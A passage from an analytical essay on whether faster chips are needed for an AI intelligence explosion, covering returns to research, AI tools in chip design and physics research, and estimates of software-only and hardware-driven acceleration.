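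Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. By the logic of Amdahl's law, which Thorstad relies on, if a tenth of the work can't speed up, the whole gets at most ten times faster. Then e can't stay above the threshold forever, because throughput stops rising once it has increased tenfold. But with λ at 1 and β at 0.2, even a tenfold increase would raise density about 15-fold in the first year, nearly four doublings, if the factories could keep up. With λ at 0.4, progress would start out at only two and a half times its old pace, which would be valuable to chipmakers but hardly an explosion.

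The intelligence explosion Thorstad argues against is also more ambitious than the one discussed here. It is a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He concedes that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A few years of chip progress in a few months would be closer to that smaller advance.

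### Discoveries that effort cannot buy

An average over 43 years could hide a few essential discoveries. In a footnote to the paper that compares research to a reactor, Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with Moore's law while the difficulty of the research rose and fell irregularly. The curve would then be smooth because the industry kept to a schedule, even if the obstacles were large or unevenly spaced.

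If this is what happened, it partly supports the reply, because it means firms could usually get past a hard obstacle by spending more. The history of the individual advances fits this fairly well. If more teams had worked on Intel's faulty high-k materials, they might have found the remedy sooner, and lucky accidents like the one with strained silicon happen more often when people run more experiments. The fin-shaped transistor took more than a decade to get from idea to production, so a lack of ideas was hardly the main obstacle there.

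Processor clock speeds are the best counterexample. They stalled in 2004 even though the industry kept increasing its research. For clock speed, r fell almost to zero, and an AI that raised research throughput by 30% in 2005 would probably have made little difference to clock speeds. The industry kept improving chips in other ways. The reply therefore depends on the industry finding another way to improve chips whenever one stops working, which has been true so far but is not guaranteed.

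Chip firms also use ideas from outside the industry, such as the mirrors for EUV lithography, which go back to Russian research in the 1970s. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that progress in another branch of materials science may lead to better chips, and that their figures don't count the cost of that research. Leaving it out would make chip research look more productive, so r could be too high. Their own conclusion still holds, because they found chip research becoming less productive despite this bias. An AI that sped up the chip firms but not the laboratories they borrow from would gradually use up the stock of ideas to borrow.

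Discoveries can also make later ideas easier to find. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of some cancer research rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. Jones's equation can't represent this because β is constant. A new kind of transistor might make many easy improvements possible, and r would then rise again for a time.

Some research also has to happen in order. A team can't refine a material until someone has chosen it, however many researchers are available. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplicated work when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Their figure of 5 comes from gradual growth, so it is a better guide to the eventual effect of a sudden boost from AI than to how soon that effect would arrive.

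### The ratio in 2026

The count of researchers ends in 2014, and chip density has grown much more slowly since then. At the pace TSMC plans for its next full step, density will grow by roughly 7% a year. If research effort is also still growing by 7% a year, r for density has fallen from about 5 to about 1. The threshold for e would then be 1 instead of 0.2, and a 30% boost in throughput would eventually make chips 30% denser instead of 3.7 times as dense. If the AI boom has made research budgets grow faster than 7% a year, which seems likely, r is even lower.

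This is the best evidence against the reply, but it covers only density, and AI developers want more calculation for their money. The speed of graphics processors has doubled about every two years, the old pace of Moore's law. Assuming the same 7% growth in research effort, r for performance would still be about 5. That figure overstates hardware progress, because some of the gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, and the number of bits can't fall much further.

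Nobody has yet settled what r is for today's chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists adding a separate hardware sector to its model as future work, along with measuring the return to research away from the "balanced growth path", the state in which everything grows at a steady rate. All the figures from 1971 to 2014 come from close to that state, whereas AI would push research well away from it. If r lies between 1 and 5, each doubling of hardware performance would have to raise research throughput by somewhere between 15% and 100% for the loop to accelerate.

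## How capable must an AI be before it speeds up chip research?

AI can speed up chip research just by taking over some of the work at chip companies, and fairly narrow programs have been doing that since about 2020. By contrast, according to premise 4, only an AI that is already very capable can find new physics.

Chip designers first describe the circuits in a programming language. They then verify that the circuits will do what they are supposed to and work out where every part should go on the silicon. Meanwhile, process engineers develop the manufacturing steps. AI has helped with all of these jobs, but there is little evidence that it has helped a lot.

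### Where to put the blocks

Macros are the largest components of a chip, such as memory arrays and processor cores. If designers place them badly, the wires between them get longer, and the chip runs slower and uses more power. No known method finds the best arrangement in a reasonable time, so people and programs search for a good one.

In 2021 a team at Google published a method for laying out chips with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to favour those that score well. The program places one macro (a large circuit block) at a time, and its score depends on the length and congestion of the wires and on how densely the parts fill the chip. Google reported that in under six hours the program produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts. The method is now called AlphaChip, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip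 design* reports that it produced layouts for three generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google also claims that AlphaChip saves thousands of hours of human work on each generation, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

Other specialists doubted nearly all of this. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, complained that Google had withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. He concluded from two independent evaluations that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a technique from the early 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the good ones, without learning anything from one chip to the next. Patrick Madden asked in *Communications of the ACM* why Google didn't run the standard tests itself if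 AlphaChip worked.

Google's team replied that the critics hadn't trained the program on other chips first, had used too little computing power and had tested it on outdated chip technology. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to meet each complaint in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, since revised). They started from the trained model that Google released in 2024, ran about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, trained for twice as long and added designs for 7-nanometre technology. They then used a commercial design tool to measure the power, speed and area of the finished layouts. Simulated annealing and human experts from IBM and two universities still did better than Google's program, with far fewer resources.

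Both sides could be right, because the outsiders tested Google's public code on public designs, while Google's claims are about its own chips. The dispute hardly matters for premise 4. If Google is right, a program that can only arrange blocks has helped design three generations of AI chips, and if the critics are right, an even simpler program would have helped at least as much.

The benefit may be small in either case. One chip engineer guessed in 2021 that better placement would improve a chip's performance by less than 1%, because there is a limit to how much it can shorten the wires. The engineer expected a larger benefit from saving time, since placement software often runs for a week and large firms have hundreds of people working on this stage. But chipmakers are used to releasing a new product every year or two, so they might use the extra time to refine the design instead of launching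 it sooner.

### Circuits, masks, recipes and materials

AlphaChip can only place macros. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a more general system, AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and automatic tests select the best. The researchers gave it the code for an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's chip designers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming TPU. But Google DeepMind acknowledged that ordinary design software had independently found the same saving later in the design process.

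The best-known numbers for verification come from companies that sell the tools. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, announced in 2023 that the chipmaker Renesas had raised its verification productivity by up to 30% with an AI tool that helps choose tests. Since 30% was the maximum, the average gain was presumably lower.

Light spreads out at the edges of very fine patterns, so engineers have to distort the pattern on a lithography mask to get the right shape on the wafer. Working out that distortion takes an enormous amount of calculation. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that moving the calculation from ordinary processors to its graphics processors made it 40 to 60 times faster, and that using an AI model to draft a nearly correct mask doubled the speed again. Most of the gain therefore came from better chips rather than AI. Today's AI chips are speeding up the work of printing the next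 ones, which is a small-scale version of the hardware loop.

An experiment published in 2023 by Lam Research, which makes equipment for fabs, comes closer to the research that determines transistor density. It was a game in which players used a simulation to find the right settings for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each trial cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. The best human engineer reached the target for $105,000. Three optimisation programs, not programmed with any knowledge of physics, beat that cost in fewer than one in twenty attempts when they started from scratch. But when the engineer did the early work before handing over to a program, the typical cost fell to $52,000.

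The programs halved the cost of reaching the target, though they could not replace the engineer. If this held for real processes, it would be a large gain from very unintelligent software. But the game covered only one manufacturing step, and a modern chip goes through hundreds that affect one another.

The search for new materials has produced the most results, but their benefits are the least certain. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a neural network trained on known crystals to predict about 380,000 new stable ones. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A chipmaker also needs to be able to deposit the material on a wafer, and predicting that a crystal is stable doesn't show whether that is possible.

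The AI models of 2026 are far more general than any of these programs. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, has shown promising results in designing hardware devices and large improvements in controlling robots. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking the model to turn a small keyboard into a game console. He could find no public instructions, but the model worked out how to control the lights and joystick from the code of two existing apps, and the games worked on the first try. This is still a long way from developing a chip process, but much of chip engineering also consists of finding out how a device behaves and writing code for it.

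### What partial help is worth

These studies measure individual tasks. How much they speed up chip research as a whole depends on how much of the work those tasks make up. Suppose that an AI takes over 30% of the work and does it five times as fast. The other 70% takes as long as before, and the AI's part shrinks from 30% of the original time to 6%. The whole job now takes 76% as long, so it goes 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not get past 1 / 0.7 = 1.43, by Amdahl's law. Other shares and speeds give these results:

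| Share of the work that AI does | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 3.57 | 10 |

An AI that does half the work five times as fast speeds up research more than one that does 30% of it instantly. Because the share of the work an AI can do matters more here than how well it does it, a moderately good AI that helps almost everyone in a chip company may be worth more than one that makes great discoveries in a single department.

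A speed-up of 1.32 is a one-off boost of about 30% to research throughput, which would not set off an explosion by itself. For the hardware loop to accelerate, each doubling of hardware performance has to raise throughput by a further 15% to 100%. Raising the AI's share from 30% to 50% at the same speed would increase throughput by another 27%, which is more than enough for one doubling at the low end of that range but far too little at the high end.

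Unreliable AI speeds up chip research less than the table suggests, because people have to check its work. If checking took a third as long as doing the tasks by hand, the 1.32 speedup would fall to 1.16. Verification is already a slow part of chip design, and a mistake that reaches the factory can cause months of delay, so chip firms have good reason to check carefully.

### Physics problems with known methods

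Physics is harder to split into tasks, but AI systems have made a lot of progress in it during 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement, using 50 unpublished research problems contributed by specialists from many areas of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the two open-weight models in the test, which anyone can download, solved 27 and 21.

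Astra at first appeared to have made several more mistakes. In Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, one of the organisers, Suvrat Raju, describes giving Astra the human solutions so that it could find its errors. Astra replied that the errors were in the human solutions, and the experts agreed after checking. About six months earlier, Raju had given a leading model one unpublished problem, and it got the answer wrong.

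Some of the problems are close to the science behind transistors. Five concern quantum phases of matter and four concern electronic structure theory, which predicts how electrons behave in a material. Astra solved all nine. But none of the test's eleven subject areas is device physics, the study of how components such as transistors work. The result therefore shows that AI can do the calculations device physics relies on, but not that it can invent a device.

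Chandra and colleagues also call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly different case. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the details. People had therefore chosen the question and made sure it had an answer, and in most cases they knew which method would work.

Even so, the results matter for chip research, because chip engineers have relied heavily on known physics. Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems without internet access, which suggests that they have memorised large parts of the research literature. A system that had memorised IBM's papers on strain might have saved Intel's engineers much of the year they spent working out why strained silicon had sped up their transistors.

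Other tests also indicate that well-posed problems are no longer much of an obstacle. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded the answers to earlier tests and found that many of the tests were broken and that the best models had nearly perfect scores. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems in which a model must reproduce a published result and 43 in which it must extend one. With access to tools, four of the five models completely solved more of the extension problems. DeepSeek and Qwen each solved about nine more.

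Scores fall steeply on questions that physicists have not answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, and Astra's average score was 14%, or between 11 and 12 problems. The full-size open models in the test averaged 5.5–6.7%, and the smaller "Flash" models 2.4–3.7%. Four AI models graded the answers without reference solutions, so the percentages could be well off. Still, 14% is a lot for problems that nobody had solved, and each solution is a small piece of new science.

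### Doing research

By late 2026, physicists were using AI in most stages of their research. During an interview with Understanding AI, Matthew Schwartz of Harvard counted 20 sessions on his computer, each using 10 to 20 AI agents on a different problem. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it finds something to correct in nearly all of them. Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, credits Opus in recent papers. Chandra and colleagues also cite work by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, who used AI agents to study jamming, the way grains lock together into a solid.

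In these cases people choose the problems and AI does much of the calculation. In a few others, AI has had less guidance. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them with little human help. The problems concerned a mathematical technique for studying quantum theories and a transition between ordinary hot space and a black hole. Physicists had already stated both problems.

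The number of papers is one sign of this activity. From January to October 2026, physicists submitted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory to the main online archive than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous two decades was 8%. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, since physicists can't read them all. Schwartz thinks many are badly written but probably sound.

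How much AI speeds up a physicist's research depends on the kind of work the physicist does. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that by the time he has a calculation to do, he is about 95% finished, because most of his work is "figuring out what to do". If AI did the remaining 5% instantly, his research would go only 1.05 times as fast. Schwartz can gain far more because he can give AI far more of his work.

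Current systems are weakest at Harlow's 95%. Chandra and colleagues find that AI agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When they asked agents for new research questions, the agents concentrated on details that a person might find dull. Agents also rarely do well at noticing when a problem is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting, as good physicists do. The researchers admit that they can't measure any of this and that others may have had different experiences. They also report that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

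### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can do the most ambitious kind of physics. An AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Most of the ingredients of general relativity were available in 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone inside a closed room. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. The missing pieces were the idea of describing gravity as the curvature of space and time, and the right equations for it. Einstein was still some way from the full theory that year, when he calculated how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and got about half the correct value.

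The test is relevant to an argument for premise 4 in the essay *AI and the doomsday scenario*, that nobody can write down a numerical target that leads from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. One such target did exist, since astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that general relativity gave this number without any adjustment. An AI in 1911 could have used it to reject bad theories. But the AI couldn't have used it to work out where to look for a good one, and an inventive theorist can usually make a wrong theory fit by adding something to it.

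Science 2.0 also points out that a theory of nature isn't settled until someone tests it. Physicists took general relativity much more seriously after an expedition measured the bending of starlight during a 1919 eclipse. A rival theory by Gunnar Nordström had predicted no bending. *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?*, a New York Times article reprinted by UDN, contrasts physics with mathematics, where a proof settles the matter. In physics, neither people nor AI can make major breakthroughs by thought alone. This limits what an AI can establish from inside a computer, however capable it is, but not what it can propose.

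The test would be hard to run fairly. Much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail for lack of data. Any later text that slipped into the training data could give away the answer. Even asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would do part of Einstein's work for the system, because he had to recognise that this was the problem.

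For chips, the test is also much too difficult. It requires an AI to discover general relativity, a new fundamental law, and no advance in transistors since 2000 has needed one. A better test would be to train an AI on what people knew in 1996, give it DARPA's request for transistors smaller than 25 nanometres, and see whether it suggested raising the channel into a fin, as Chenming Hu's team did. An AI could pass this test even if it failed the 1911 test completely.

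### Famous theorems and ordinary tasks

Even if an AI passed the 1911 test, Premise 4 would hold only if the AI were also very capable in general, since the sequencing objection is about an AI so capable that faster chips no longer matter. The record of 2026 makes it hard to believe that a machine able to do the hardest intellectual work can also do nearly all the easier work, though this was reasonable to assume until recently.

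In 2000, when a group of mathematicians offered $1 million prizes for seven unsolved problems, the mathematician Alain Connes called the problems "totally inaccessible to computers". In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of them, a question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that OpenAI then released 719 papers in one day, containing the model's solutions to at least 372 other open problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and the company's Claude agent had proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models had struggled with arithmetic only three years earlier.

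In the same months, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. The first round had 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of one another. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Epoch AI, the models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed on open-ended ones.

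*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer models in the November round did not meet the employee standard on any task either. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

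The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's mathematical results came from an unreleased model, which may be stronger than anything Epoch AI could test. But an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems in mathematics by the beginning of August, and the version released to the public in September was among those that fell short in October. Epoch AI's sample is also small, and its staff were judging systems that might replace them. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 percentage points in under six weeks, so the gap could close soon. But it was still large when AI was already solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century.

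Other evidence also suggests that AI's abilities are uneven. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They think AI could surpass people in fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged" because it matches experts at many tasks but falls well behind people at others. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wants.

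### Would judgement carry over?

A defender of premise 4 can reply that mathematics is a special case because its problems are already defined and a computer can check the proofs. An AI can therefore practise on millions of problems and learn from every result. Physics has few of these advantages. Chandra and colleagues describe research as building a theory, asking the right questions of it, turning those questions into calculations and finally calculating. To do the earlier stages well, an AI would need good judgement about what matters, when to give up and which results are surprising, and such judgement would be useful in almost any job.

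On balance, the two sets of failures in 2026 support this reply. Physicists complain that AI agents dwell on uninteresting details and don't change direction, and Epoch AI found that models stick to their first attempts and miss the key findings. These look like the same weakness. If they are, whatever fixes it in physics will probably fix it in other fields, and an AI able to create a new theory would be strong at most intellectual work, including AI research.

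One reason for doubt is that many mathematicians thought their hardest problems required this kind of judgement too. Some now complain that OpenAI's papers contain no surprising ideas, and one expert on the fluid problem told Mint that the solution was "a bit of a Frankenstein" assembled from different areas of research. That is a fair criticism of the mathematics, but it also means the model solved the problem without the insight people had expected to need. A system that tries an enormous number of combinations might make some discoveries in physics the same way. A second reason is that human ability is uneven. Einstein's judgement in physics didn't make him better than other people at most jobs, although skills may transfer more easily within an AI that learned them all in the same training.

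Physicists disagree about how soon AI will have this judgement. David Kaplan expects AI agents to replace the best theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton within two to three years. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on physics and mathematics, finds this unlikely in *Some Notes on AI*. But he expects AI to soon outdo people at the long calculations that fill much of the field, which he considers increasingly irrelevant.

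So premise 4 is plausible if new physics means a new fundamental law and the AI has to find it alone. It is much less plausible if new physics means a new manufacturing process. Chip research has unusually clear goals, because engineers can measure how much current a transistor leaks, how fast it switches and how much space it takes up. In this respect, looking for a better transistor is more like looking for a proof than a theory of quantum gravity. Where the search needs judgement, chip companies already employ thousands of people who have it. The main difference from mathematics is that someone has to build a transistor to test it, while a computer can check a proof in minutes.

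## Would an AI that can do physics still need faster hardware?

An AI that can invent a new kind of transistor by itself still benefits from more computing power, which can improve each system's answers, let more copies run at once, and make each copy faster and cheaper to run. These differences matter for human researchers too. A laboratory that hires a brilliant physicist still has only one physicist, who works at a certain speed for a certain salary. The redundancy conclusion holds that an AI this good no longer needs better chips, so its invention comes too late to matter, but this treats capability as a single quantity.

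A developer with more computing power can train a larger successor. Eth and Davidson describe GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2. GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense, while GPT-3 could translate between languages and write working programs. Nobody knows how much scaling up by a similar amount would improve an AI that was already as good as a physicist, but there is no obvious reason for improvement to stop at the level of a human professional.

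If an AI can do physics, the strongest argument that it wouldn't need faster hardware seems to be the number of copies existing chips could run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the daily output by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count per run is off by a factor of ten.

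But the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's systems. The first AI able to find new physics may well need far more tokens for a day's work. If it needed 10,000 times as many, OpenAI could run only 2,000 copies, even after taking every chip away from its customers. Chips ten times better would raise that to 20,000.

Extra copies are also a poor substitute for speed when each step depends on the one before. If a derivation takes a thousand steps of an hour each, it takes six weeks however many copies are available, and three weeks if each copy runs twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same problem in AI research, where adding researchers may not speed up work that has to happen in order. Faster memory helps here more than extra transistors, because a chip has to read a model's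 weights from memory for each token it generates.

The cost of running the AI determines what people use it for. A company paying $1,000 an hour might have it work only on the new transistor. If the price were $1 an hour, the company could also have it check circuits, write simulation code and reread every old paper on strained silicon.

An AI could use more computing power unless each of its important problems was either solved or held up by something else, such as a laboratory experiment. An AI that can do physics would still be far from solving them all.

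### Why software would probably come first

Faster chips would still be useful to an AI that can do physics, but that doesn't make premise 1 true. An intelligence explosion might start without them, and many researchers expect it to.

Their main reason is delay. AI research is digital, and a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately. Fine-tuning an existing model is much faster than training a new one, which takes about three months. AI companies can also collect training data from their own staff's work. Forethought adds that the tasks in chip research are more varied, so automating all of them would take longer. It expects developers to start with the improvements that bring results soonest and, when those run out, to move on to chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting.

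Software also improves faster than hardware at the moment. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly developers have reduced the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. For training language models, efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a figure that leaves out improvements made after the main training. The cost of running the models halved about every 3.6 months, but that includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of six months, roughly midway between the two figures. At that rate, software becomes 16 times as efficient in the two years it takes graphics processors to double in speed.

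Other fields have improved at very different rates. Efficiency took 15 or 16 months to double in image recognition and 25 days in the video game Dota. Nearly half of the families of computer algorithms that Eth and Davidson cite had hardly improved in decades, at least on very large problems. If AI moved to a different kind of software, its recent rate of improvement might not carry over.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

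Forethought expects the loops to start in order and to keep running once they have started, which gives three types of intelligence explosion:

| Type | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Making the new chips (many months) | 75% | 18 orders of magnitude |
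| Full-stack | All of this, plus the physical work of making chips | Building new fabs (years) | 90% | 23 orders of magnitude |

Forethought gives chip production by itself an 80% chance of sustaining an acceleration, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software. The figure for production is the highest because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, even if nobody improves the design. Scarce raw materials could weaken that loop, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The percentages are judgements informed by data, and Davidson and colleagues describe their explanations as qualitative only. The percentages leave out wars, regulation and other human obstacles.

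Forethought's percentages bear on the redundancy conclusion. Any case in which software can accelerate alone is also a case in which software and chips can accelerate together. The difference between the 75% and 50% estimates is therefore a 25% chance that software would fall short alone but that adding the chip loop would be enough. In another 15% of cases, acceleration would also require adding chip production.

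The room for improvement is how many orders of magnitude effective compute could grow before reaching practical physical limits. For software, Forethought assumes that training the first AI as good as top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations. A human brain needs only about 10²⁴ to learn what it knows, so software could become 5 orders of magnitude more efficient by matching the brain. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that another 7 might be possible. The summary of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives 13 for software, but the two parts add up to 12, and all of Forethought's totals use 12.

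Chip technology adds 6 orders of magnitude if chips approach Landauer's limit, which is probably a generous assumption. Chip production adds 5 using energy captured on Earth, and capturing the sun's entire energy output would add another 9. With 12 from software, the total is 32. Forethought converts these figures into jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, each worth about 3 orders of magnitude. Software would then provide about four jumps and chip technology about two.

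An AI that had just become able to do new physics might still have most of those jumps ahead of it. More room for improvement also allows a higher top speed, because progress can accelerate for longer. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling about every day instead of every three months.

### Could software do it alone?

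Forethought's 50% estimate for software depends mainly on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 when AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed.

Forethought cites Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r in AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues rely on a study by Ho and Whitfill, who compared progress in three areas of AI research with the number of people publishing papers in them. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the lowest goes down to 0.38.

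Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how fast an explosion might be. They averaged each parameter over the three areas, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as it is today after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

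The weak point of this calculation is λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work normally keeps the gain below double. If the ratio of λ to β stays the same, lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold pace to about two years, and lowering it to 0.4, the value from the chess program Stockfish, delays it to about four and a half years.

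The choice of r matters as well. With λ at 1, the method gives these results:

| r | How long each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Davidson and Houlden's low end) | 2.8 times as long | Never |
| 1.2 (their central estimate, and Ho and Whitfill's lowest) | 89% | 3 years |
| 1.9 (Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate) | 72% | 15 months |
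| 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden's high end) | 61% | 10 months |

In the 1.2 case, software has to become a million times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. That would use up half the room for improvement that Forethought thinks software has.

According to Chan and colleagues, the true r could be lower than estimated because the estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps much more in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, similar discoveries would have helped less. They also say r could be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better use of tools. Most estimates also count a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a genius may do work that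 no number of mediocre researchers could.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get round this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research has some of the same advantage, since an AI can try a change to a training method and measure whether it worked.

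### Chips for experiments

Even a software explosion needs chips, because AI researchers test ideas by training models. A million AI researchers sharing too few chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

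If a company gets 100 times as much research labour, its progress speeds up about 13-fold with no more chips and 100-fold with 100 times as many. An additional chip is worth more to the company as its AI researchers improve, contrary to what the redundancy conclusion implies.

Tadepalli thinks this has already happened at Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Once Tadepalli counts that extra computing power separately, AI's share falls below 50%.

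Whether a limited supply of chips could stop a software explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, and its software then becomes ten times as efficient.

- If small experiments remain informative, the company can now run 1,000 experiments of the old size on the same chips. Labour and experiments both grow tenfold.
- If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, the company still gets only 100. It uses its more efficient software to train a more ambitious model, and the experiments have to become more ambitious too. Only labour grows.

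The two cases can lead to opposite results. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's λ and β gives an r of about 1.4. Suppose labour and computing power grew equally fast in the years they studied, so that their r reflects the effect of both. In the first case, r stays at 1.4 and the loop accelerates. In the second, only the labour part of Tadepalli's formula applies, so r falls to 0.55 × 1.4, or about 0.8, and the loop fades.

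This rough calculation agrees with a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, because better algorithms have let researchers run experiments with less computing power in the past. But that doesn't help if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs, since the same algorithms reduce the computing power needed for those runs by the same factor.

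Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from very small ones, and AI might find ways to predict more. METR's investigation of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how well that conclusion would hold up with far more AI researchers.

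If experiments do have to grow, an explosion needs more computing power, and something close to premise 1 is true. But a company can get more computing power by buying more of the chips it already uses. It would run into limits on money, electricity and factory capacity before it strictly needed a new transistor.

### Faster pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows a sharp acceleration in how quickly the company's models are improving at predicting text. It covers the models OpenAI has pretrained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Log-perplexity, also called loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it on its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on a typical guess (assuming natural logarithms).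 GPT-4 scored 0.91. A 2026 model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

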